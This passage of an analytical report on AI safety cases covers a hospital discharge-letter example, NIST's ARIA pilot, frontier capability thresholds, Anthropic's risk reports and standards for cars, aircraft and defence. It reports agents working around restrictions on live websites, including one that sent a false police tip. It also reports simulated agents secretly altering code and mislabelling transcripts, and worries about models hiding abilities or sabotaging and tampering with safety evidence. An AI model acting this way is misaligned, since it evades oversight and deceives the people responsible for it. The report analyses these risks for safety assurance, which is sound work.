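| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

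The rows cannot be compared with each other because the applications and tasks differ. Within each row, the kind of test made a large difference. The travel planner looked safer with fixed prompts than with ordinary users, while the meal planner looked more dangerous. The television guide did worse with ordinary users than with people who were trying to break it. A hospital therefore could not predict the risk in use by applying a standard correction to a score from fixed prompts.

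Each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, which may explain some of the differences. One meal prompt asked for burgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few users are likely to request.

Annotators also had difficulty judging the answers. In the first round of assessments, they had to decide 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 cases (15%) they could not. Ward 7 will probably have similar trouble unless it defines a "serious dose error" before the pharmacist starts checking.

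GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA does not certify applications. NIST plans to let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### Keeping a model to its task

A safety case for using a model to draft letters assumes that the model does nothing else. The easiest way to restrict the model is to write the limits into its instructions, such as "do not recommend treatments". Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse, because the model has to enforce its own restrictions. Feakins and colleagues report some early success with such instructions in general use, but say they have yet to be tested in the context of safety-critical systems.

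NIST's ARIA pilot gives a rough idea of how often limits fail. In a calibrated set of 267 judgements, annotators found a broken rule in 49, or 18%. This rate is a poor guide to normal use, because the pilot included deliberate attacks and counted cases where an application withheld information it should have given.

Another approach is to let the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, as Talk2Drive does. The model then cannot invent a manoeuvre, but it can still choose the wrong one. In one test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. The speech software returned empty text, but Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a left lane change. A line of conventional code that rejected empty requests would have prevented this.

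Software around the model can impose firmer limits, which do not depend on the model following instructions. On Ward 7, the hospital could replace the text box with a single button marked "Draft letter", so that doctors cannot ask for treatment advice. Conventional code could fill in the medicines and allergies, leaving the model to write only the account of the patient's stay. The model would then have less to do, but its account could still contain an invented diagnosis.

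Filters on the model's inputs and outputs need the same attention to context. Practitioners quoted in AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* concluded that developers cannot "copy-paste" such safeguards between applications. A filter that blocks any mention of opioid doses might suit a public chatbot, but on Ward 7 it could remove a patient's morphine dose from the letter.

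These outside limits apply only to people who reach the model through the hospital's software. Anyone who obtained the hospital's access key could send requests directly to the model, which could still do everything its supplier allows.

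## Risks that no stated purpose covers

A safety argument for one use covers only the hazards of that use. Ward 7's safety case could be correct in every detail while someone in another country uses the same model to write malware. Such an argument also leaves out stolen or published copies of the model, use inside the developer's own company, and agents that go beyond their task. To assess these risks, developers have to test what a model can do before anyone has chosen a purpose for it.

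### How risks escape a stated purpose

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. The company also blocked attempts to use the models for cyberattacks and surveillance, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). A model can help such users even when it works correctly, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, some hazards come from what a system can do rather than from its failures. Greater accuracy makes discharge letters safer but also makes the model more useful to someone planning an attack.

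Only a few people need to have such plans for the risk to be serious. If 100 million people use a model and one in 10 million of them wants to build a biological weapon, that is ten people. Those ten would be just as dangerous even if every organisation that uses the model had a sound safety case for its own application.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of weights to what aviation engineers call a "particular risk", such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts through power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Theft likewise defeats several protections at once, because filters, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer runs the model.

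Some developers publish their models' weights, and attackers use those models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack. The centre thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

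Developers also use models they have not released. In mid-2026 Anthropic's staff relied heavily on an internal model, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company had no plans to release it, so a safety case written for release would not have covered it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model that works throughout an AI company could influence how the company trains the next model and tamper with the evidence about whether that model is safe.

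An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can also cause harm unrelated to its task. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, a hazard that an analyst would be unlikely to list for a coding task. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found agents that secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions.

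General-purpose evaluation has a clear advantage for risks that fall outside any stated purpose. If a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, this is true for every customer, every stolen copy and every use that nobody thought of. The developer also has to find out early whether the model can help, because nobody can recall weights that have spread.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds to decide when to tighten security and limit deployment. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has four thresholds and recommends that any developer whose model crosses one make a "strong argument" for safety.

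| Threshold | A model crosses it if it could | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons** | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause one, through the product or stolen weights |
| **New chemical or biological weapons** | Replace the few experts whose skills a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same, even for well-funded teams |
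| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings** | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The model will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research** | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | State-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

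"Misaligned" means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The insiders in the last row include the company's own chief executive.

The threshold for automated research is the most precise. It requires the pace of progress to double, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. If a normal year's gains in computing power and methods together have the same effect as nine times as much computing power, doubling the pace means the equivalent of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much in one year. The other thresholds rely on phrases such as "significantly help", and Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

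None of the four is about cyberattacks, although early frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls this omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks developers have to deal with them in practice.

Anthropic used to make firmer promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy required safeguards for each level of capability, and that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections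 would set the pace. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it still promises to delay as needed until it can make the strong argument.

Anthropic's new policy resembles a safety case more closely than the old one, because it calls for an argument instead of a fixed list of safeguards. But the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision, whereas in the nuclear and offshore industries an independent regulator can stop the work if the argument is poor.

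### The cyber inability template

To make an inability argument is to claim that a model is safe because it is not capable of causing a specified harm, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example for cyberattacks, built from claims, the evidence for them, and "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail.

| Claim | Proposed support | Possible defeater |
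|---|---|---|
| **C1.1:** Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | C2.1 and C2.2 | |
| **C2.1:** Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | C3.1 and similar claims about other attackers and targets | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| **C2.2:** New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, and plans to revise the case or withdraw the model | Harm spreads too fast, or the company resists a withdrawal |
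| **C3.1:** The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | C4.1 and C4.2 | |
| **C4.1, C4.2:** The model stays below set scores on finding and exploiting software flaws | C6.1 and similar claims | |
| **C5.1, C5.2:** The tasks and the score limits reflect real attacks | Experiments with people, and expert opinion | Testers choose tasks that the model does badly |
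| **C6.1:** The model stays below the limit in one kind of test, such as an automated one | C7.1 | |
| **C7.1:** The test results show this | Results and an independent review | |
| **C8.1:** Testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities | Extra training, added tools and audits | Attackers have better data or methods |
| **C8.2:** The model did not hide its abilities | Extra training on the tasks | The training fails to reveal a hidden ability |

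Other claims state that each list is complete, for example that the developer has chosen the right attackers and targets.

The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Suppose there are 40 tasks, and with only an internet search, non-experts solve 4 and apprentices solve 16. If non-experts using the model solve 9, the claim about them holds. But if the testers then connect the model to standard hacking tools and it solves 17 by itself, anyone who could set up those tools could match an apprentice, and the claim fails. The template therefore needs C8.1 as well as a low score.

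To limit the work, a developer starts with the "easiest" route to harm, the one that needs the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model cannot help with that route, it is unlikely to be a high concern on others. This may not hold for expert attackers, who could use a half-correct idea about a software flaw that would be useless to a beginner, so a developer should test with experts too.

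The template also measures attackers' skill, not how many attacks they can carry out. Suppose a criminal can attack 10 companies a week alone and 200 with the model, using the same methods. The criminal is no more skilled but can carry out 20 times as many attacks. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged this gap, and the National Cyber Security Centre's report suggests that it was important.

Publishing the weights especially weakens C2.2. If a new kind of attack appears, a developer can switch off the model on its own computers but not other people's copies. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for a model with published weights may need more foresight.

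Their template treats each claim as true or false, though they suggest adding probabilities. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The model might still be harmless if one of the claims is false, but the argument would not show it. McDermid and colleagues are more sceptical, and say it is unclear how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works.

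### When a model has the capability

Once a model can do something dangerous, the developer needs a different argument. Goemans and colleagues describe two. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave well even though it could cause harm.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies mainly on control. Filters block dangerous exchanges, and trusted users can apply for exemptions. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a goal of building its own method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the outsiders' combined efforts. This is useful evidence about attacks on the filters, but filters protect only the traffic that passes through them.

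*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who helped train and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and most of the others came from deliberate tests, leaving 62 that were neither. The search provides some reassurance, but it could have missed conversations, and it came too late to prevent any harm.

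Anthropic combines all three types of argument to argue that its models will not sabotage its work. Its *Risk Report* (2026) begins with inability, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's checks. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

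The LessWrong forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* identifies the claim about covert capabilities as the most important. Many later claims treat a lack of observed sabotage as evidence that little occurs, which is sound reasoning only if a model could not hide its sabotage.

Tests for the capabilities themselves are also becoming less informative. Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research have begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer register improvements. If a model gets nearly every task right, the test can show that it is capable but not how much more it can do. Anthropic still judged that its models were below the threshold, but with less confidence than before.

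Governments know about secret attack methods, so they can sometimes run tests that developers cannot. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials also used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims one. The Information reported in November that the administration has refused to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the tests are. Access before release would also not address the risks of a model like Model 2 that a company keeps for itself.

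### The assurance engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the safety case without the engineering behind it. An aircraft, they say, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests, such as those for bird strikes on engines, are only one part of the argument. But safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly justify a release after development has finished, when the model "is presented as safe because the developer cannot find issues".

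Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis too limited. Developers start with capabilities and catastrophes, and one influential paper defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The group asks whether a fault that could cause smaller harms first, such as a developer giving a model the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only when it could kill thousands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise notes that safety engineers usually list hazards and paths to harm first, then argue that they have dealt with each.

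In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues support C2.2, the claim about new kinds of attack, directly with evidence such as a monitoring plan. Feakins and colleagues also object to this, because the template includes no explanation of why the evidence is enough. A reviewer who reads that a company monitors for new attacks still needs to know how quickly it would notice one and how much damage the attack could do by then.

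Their alternative begins before training and continues until the developer retires the model. The developer lists hazardous events, tries to remove each one, reduces the risk of those it cannot remove, and records who accepted the risk that remains. For biological weapons, the steps might be:

1. Identify the source of the hazard, such as dangerous biology in the training data, which a developer cannot remove completely.
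2. Train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests.
3. Add another safeguard for the requests that still get through, such as training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. Record what remains, including side effects. Training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users, for example.

Feakins and colleagues put the results into a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two example hazards appear below it, weapons capabilities and a model that deceives its developers. For each hazard, the developer argues separately about development, deployment and the period after release.

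Starting early would make some safeguards stronger. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data, a thief who steals the weights does not get that knowledge, though the thief could try to add it back. A filter that the developer adds at release gives no protection after a theft. Engineers who analyse failures in advance routinely look for common-cause failures, so they might also have caught the fault in Anthropic's contractor system, where one setting controlled both the blocking and the logging.

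Frontier developers can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Goemans and colleagues limit their template to decisions about release, but say that earlier decisions also matter. They begin with an attacker, a method and a target, which is a form of hazard analysis, and suggest using established engineering methods to check that the list of risks is complete. Feakins and colleagues themselves say that the "threat models" in frontier safety cases resemble hazardous events. Anthropic's 2026 report also covers internal use and training, which a case about release alone would omit.

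Another reply is that nobody can design a language model the way engineers design an engine. An engineer can calculate the load on a fan blade before building it, but a developer often learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, so some of the justification has to come after development. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may work poorly for such models, and that the field lacks standards from which to derive safety requirements. Their diagram is an illustration based on published research, and no developer has shown that using it leads to a safer model.

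Their use of ALARP, the British rule that risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", is less convincing. They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems infinitely severe in a standard risk calculation, and suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But ALARP does not apply to risks too great for any operator to run. Someone would first have to decide whether a small chance of extinction is too great, and a single company has no obvious right to decide that for everyone else.

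The engineers' strongest point is about timing. A developer that spends a fortune training a model before first asking whether it is dangerous has fewer options and a strong incentive to conclude that it is safe. It would help to test the model's capabilities during training and to use a list of hazards when choosing the training data.

### Whether extreme risks are remote

Besides criticising the methods, Bloomfield and Rushby argued in October 2025 that existential threats from AI were remote, because general intelligence requires "real intelligence" and current technology was a long way from it. They called the focus on such threats a distraction that amounted to regulatory capture, meaning it served the companies more than the public. They thought it was more urgent to address failures and misuse of "fairly good" AI, only a little more powerful than the systems of the time.

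They were right about misuse, because the blocked weapons research and the rise in cyberattacks both involved models that people could already use, and neither required superintelligence.

Their view that extreme risks are remote has held up less well. In the same month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a rating of "very low" to the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", partly because of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. It also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. METR, a research group that tests AI models, agreed that catastrophic risks were low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's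 Risk Report* (2026). But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

This evidence shows that AI is speeding up AI development, which makes it hard to rely on a forecast that dangerous capabilities are a long way off. It does not show that a catastrophe is near. But existential threats would call for very strong assurance, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept, so a low probability of catastrophe is no reason to stop looking for the capabilities that would raise it.

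They suggest that defences against such threats would lie outside the AI system, such as people acting together to destroy it. But people would first need to know that the system was dangerous, and capability tests are one of the few ways to find out early.

### "All foreseeable uses" as a purpose

A developer might try to combine the two approaches by declaring that its model's purpose is everything people will foreseeably do with it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this by sketching a safety case for widespread deployment, in which many users can have open-ended interactions with the system.

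A chatbot's developer can estimate how often it makes ordinary mistakes by sampling real conversations at random, which show how people use it in a way that a benchmark does not. If experts found no dangerous medical advice in 3,000 of these conversations, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained any. But if people had a billion conversations with the chatbot each month, that limit would still allow up to a million dangerous ones a month.

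Random sampling is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Suppose a random rewording of a forbidden request gets past the filters once in 10,000 attempts. Few ordinary users would ever see this. An attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then share the wording with others. The failure rate depends on how hard people try, so no fixed operational profile can represent it.

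Listing the hazards would be even harder, because the list would have to cover every job, country and kind of user. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases, even when the case covers only cyberattacks.

An inability argument is easier to test than a claim that a model is safe for all foreseeable uses, because it covers only one kind of harm, though across every use. Ward 7's safety case is also narrower, since it covers one use and tries to include every hazard in it. Testers know what to look for in both, but they would not know when to stop testing the general claim, which covers every harm in every use.

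Ward 7 therefore still depends on arguments that only the developer can make. The hospital can check its own letters, but it cannot see the developer's other customers, the security of the weights or the models that the developer's staff use.

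## Standards for road vehicles, aircraft and defence

Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and arms suppliers have long made a separate safety argument for each product, and their industries have standards for what that argument must contain. The standards differ in who judges the argument. A carmaker can often use its own assessors, while an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator before the aircraft carries passengers.

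### Four standards for one car

A self-driving car might miss a stop sign for several reasons, and different standards deal with them. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip in the camera. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended function, applies if every part works but low sun hides the sign. ISO/PAS 8800 covers weaknesses in the AI itself, such as a model trained on too few faded signs. UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole vehicle with no human driver to notice a sign the system misses.

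Under ISO 26262, engineers describe what a system does in the car and rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Suppose a fault could kill someone in a situation that arises on almost every drive. The level is B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, but D if the car has no driver and nobody else can step in. This change in how people use the car means the same part needs much stronger evidence.

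The company compiles a safety case, and at the higher levels an assessor independent of the development team judges whether the work is good enough. The assessor may work for the same company. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers commonly require it in their contracts with suppliers.

ISO 21448 starts from a description of the intended function, its limits and the ways drivers might misuse it. Engineers then look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that expose a weakness. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They can fix or exclude the known hazardous scenarios, but they have to drive and simulate widely to find the unknown ones. Since no amount of driving proves that none are left, the developer sets a limit on the remaining risk and collects enough evidence that the risk is within it. Collecting that evidence involves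 all the difficulties of testing for rare failures.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. One clause of the final draft covers assurance arguments, including their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Another covers how engineers derive requirements for the AI, including the choice of measures and thresholds. In the stop-sign example, this was the step where a detector could earn a passing score and still fail its safety requirements.

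The documents are linked by the requirements that the vehicle team gives the AI team and the limitations that the AI team reports in return. As Hawkins explains, the vehicle team uses ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to decide what the AI must achieve. The AI team refines this into more detailed requirements, and must trace each one to a vehicle requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. It then reports any requirement that the AI does not meet, or meets for only some inputs. If a sign detector works in light fog but not in dense fog, for example, the vehicle team can restrict where the car drives or add another source of information about signs.

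ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It came out in December 2024, and ISO already lists it for revision.

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600 in April 2020. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics that the developer must address, including passengers, maintenance, and other road users who behave badly. It sets no pass mark for road tests and prescribes no technology. A developer can use its work under the ISO standards as evidence and use UL 4600's lists to look for gaps. An independent assessor checks the case.

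UL 4600 also calls for measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road. Waymo, for example, could measure the share of freeway closures that its cars enter. The standard is voluntary, so adopting it doesn't give a regulator any power to stop a company's cars when that share rises.

### Why aircraft software rules do not fit neural networks

For conventional aircraft software, engineers write requirements, trace the code back to them and test until they have exercised all the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why this doesn't work for neural networks. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a network. The usual measure of test coverage also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test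 can achieve 100% coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has introduced "learning assurance", which requires the company seeking approval to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and works on new or slightly altered inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the model's data, training and verification, making a W.

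The evidence includes records of where the data came from, results on independent data and a numerical bound on how well the model generalises. The company must also show that the model did not get worse when engineers moved it to the aircraft's computer. EASA wants explanations that pilots can use and recordings that investigators can examine after an accident.

EASA will not yet accept machine learning for the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA excludes levels A and B for now because the industry has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it.

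Stopping at level C is sensible because of the testing time that higher levels would require. The levels set how carefully developers must work, not a failure rate for the software, but aviation guidance does set limits on how often whole systems may fail. For large aeroplanes, a failure in the class that normally corresponds to level C should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 test machines could complete in four months. The limit for the next class up is one failure in 10 million hours, which would take the same machines 34 years to show.

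### Separate operating domains for the system and the model

EASA requires an operational domain for the whole system and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the model. Carmakers apply the term ODD to the whole vehicle, so a supplier to both industries has to check which meaning a customer intends.

Werner and colleagues explain that the model's ODD has to be more detailed, because developers use it to select training data and judge whether the data is complete. It should give the range of each input and how often different values occur. EASA also wants developers to trace each of these parameters to its counterpart in the system's operational domain, where one exists.

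Suppose a collision-avoidance system is designed for aircraft that fly at up to 250 metres a second. Two such aircraft meeting head-on could approach each other at 500 metres a second. If the developers trained the model only on closing speeds of up to 400, the fastest head-on encounters would be inside the system's domain but outside the model's. The description of each domain could look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would find the gap only by comparing the two.

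Werner and colleagues tested their method on a system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice to pilots. The tables are too big to store easily on certified aircraft computers, but compressing them loses some of the information, so an additional mechanism called Safety Net keeps the compressed data correct. This is an unusually favourable case for machine learning, because the original table gives the correct advice for every situation it covers.

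### Where Europe's aviation rules stand

In late 2026, EASA's framework is still a mixture of proposals and guidance:

- **Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024):** This covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). EASA describes it as a usable set of objectives but not definitive guidance.
- **NPA 2025-07 (November 2025):** This "notice of proposed amendment" would turn the approach into detailed specifications, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.
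- **Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026):** EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, where a person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.
- **ED-324/ARP6983:** This joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International would give companies an agreed way to meet regulators' requirements. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with publication due by 31 December 2026.

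The joint standard is already behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, while the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use the standard to support its rules.

An aircraft manufacturer still needs approval to use AI while EASA is writing the rules. EASA can set conditions for an individual project and use the concept paper to explain what it expects. Once the rules are finished, a company may be able to propose a different method from ED-324, but it will have to persuade EASA that the method is as good.

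### Judging the process or the model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of a general framework. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network's purpose, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA and the company then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, add that the requirements for the network were not relaxed even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

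The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. It wants requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour outside the intended conditions, and evidence about these properties from the deployed system.

This concern is fair, because a careful team can still produce a bad model. But a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was developed, because the developers may have trained it on the test data. Each kind of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the other, and at level C or below it is often practical to collect both.

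The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". By contrast, Paterson and colleagues argued that good performance alone does not establish that a road-sign detector is safe. The committee's position is defensible only if engineers derive the thresholds from the hazards. ED-324 keeps the usual hazard assessment for the aircraft, so the strength of that position depends largely on how well engineers translate the assessment's results into thresholds for the model.

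### Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence's main safety standard for suppliers, Defence Standard 00-056, requires a safety case. The supplier must describe the equipment's military use and provide evidence such as hazard analyses, trials and service records. The standard binds a supplier when the ministry puts it in the contract. Independent auditors can examine the case, but a named person in defence remains responsible for accepting the risk to life.

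In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a policy on "dependable" AI. Defence organisations must follow its first part, a directive that puts five ethical principles into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Teams assess the ethical risks of each project, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Defence organisations also appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

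JSP 936 applies in addition to the safety case. A targeting aid could meet a limit on dangerous malfunctions even though its operator can't understand why it picked out a particular vehicle. Under the policy, that is a reason to question the project even if the equipment is safe for the soldiers who use it.

Military use is also unusually hard to specify in advance. A unit may take equipment designed for a desert into a city, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create the conditions in which the AI fails. Test results from ordinary exercises provide little evidence about failures that an opponent is trying to cause.

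### The standards compared

| Standard | What the applicant states about use | Argument it demands | Main evidence | Who judges | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 26262** | The system's function and driving situations | Faults pose no unreasonable risk | Hazard ratings, design analysis, tests | Assessor independent of the developers | Voluntary, often in contracts |
| **ISO 21448** | Intended function, limits and foreseeable misuse | Weaknesses without a fault pose no unreasonable risk | Scenario tests, simulation, driving | Usually the carmaker, before release | Voluntary, often in contracts |
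| **ISO/PAS 8800** | The AI's inputs and role in the vehicle | AI errors pose no unreasonable risk | Data records, model tests, design measures | Usually the carmaker's safety assessors | Voluntary |
| **UL 4600** | The driverless vehicle, its ODD and its whole life | A complete safety case for the vehicle | Any that supports the claims, plus road measurements | Independent assessor | Voluntary |
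| **EASA framework** | Users, tasks and both operating domains | The AI is trustworthy for its intended function | Learning assurance, human factors, safety assessment | EASA | Proposed, but EASA can apply conditions to a project |
| **ED-324/ARP6983** | The model's function and ODD | The model meets requirements set by the aircraft's safety assessment | Data, training and verification records | Aviation regulator | Draft |
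| **Defence Standard 00-056** | Military application and environment | The system is safe for that use | Analyses, trials, service records | Ministry of Defence, with independent auditors | Through contracts |
| **JSP 936** | How defence will use the AI | The use is responsible and the AI dependable | Ethical risk assessment and assurance records | Senior defence officials or ministers, depending on risk | Yes, within defence |

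### Language models and the limits of the standards

Most of these documents assume that the applicant or a cooperating supplier can describe how the model was developed. Learning assurance requires a record from the raw data to the exact version in the aircraft. A company that buys access to a closed language model cannot produce this record. It also cannot easily write an ODD for the model, because free text has no equivalent of a limit such as maximum closing speed.

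EASA's plans include language models, but the detailed work is at an early stage. Issue 02 of the concept paper places them under "hybrid AI", which is to be covered later, and Ryan reports that they were among the research topics at EASA's conference in September 2026. One of the ten finalists in a competition there was FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps crews organise information and compare options. Its maker emphasises that the pilot still decides. This lowers the risk if pilots notice bad advice, but EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, and a separate report on them is also still a draft.

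Language models may enter aviation sooner through office work. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On that basis, an engineer could use a language model to draft a maintenance instruction, provided that a colleague checked every step against the original documents and didn't just read the draft quickly. As on Ward 7, the safety argument then depends on whether people keep checking after months of good drafts.

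For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 covers interactions between the vehicle and outside AI that could affect safety, but not the development of the outside AI, such as a language model in a remote data centre. ISO says carmakers can use the document as a reference where no other guidance exists. A carmaker whose voice assistant relies on such a model must still handle wrong or late answers, but the standard does not require the model's developer to help, for example by assuring the model as a safety element out of context.

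Even for AI inside the car, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the general principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. That makes it less likely to go out of date quickly, but engineers have to work out what evidence would be convincing for a language model.

### Systems that keep learning

A model that changes during use is even harder to fit into the standards. The first issue of ED-324 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed, and only at level C or below. The FAA also limits its initial approvals to "learned" AI, excluding AI that is still "learning". Test evidence applies to the version tested, so it may not apply to a model that has updated itself in flight.

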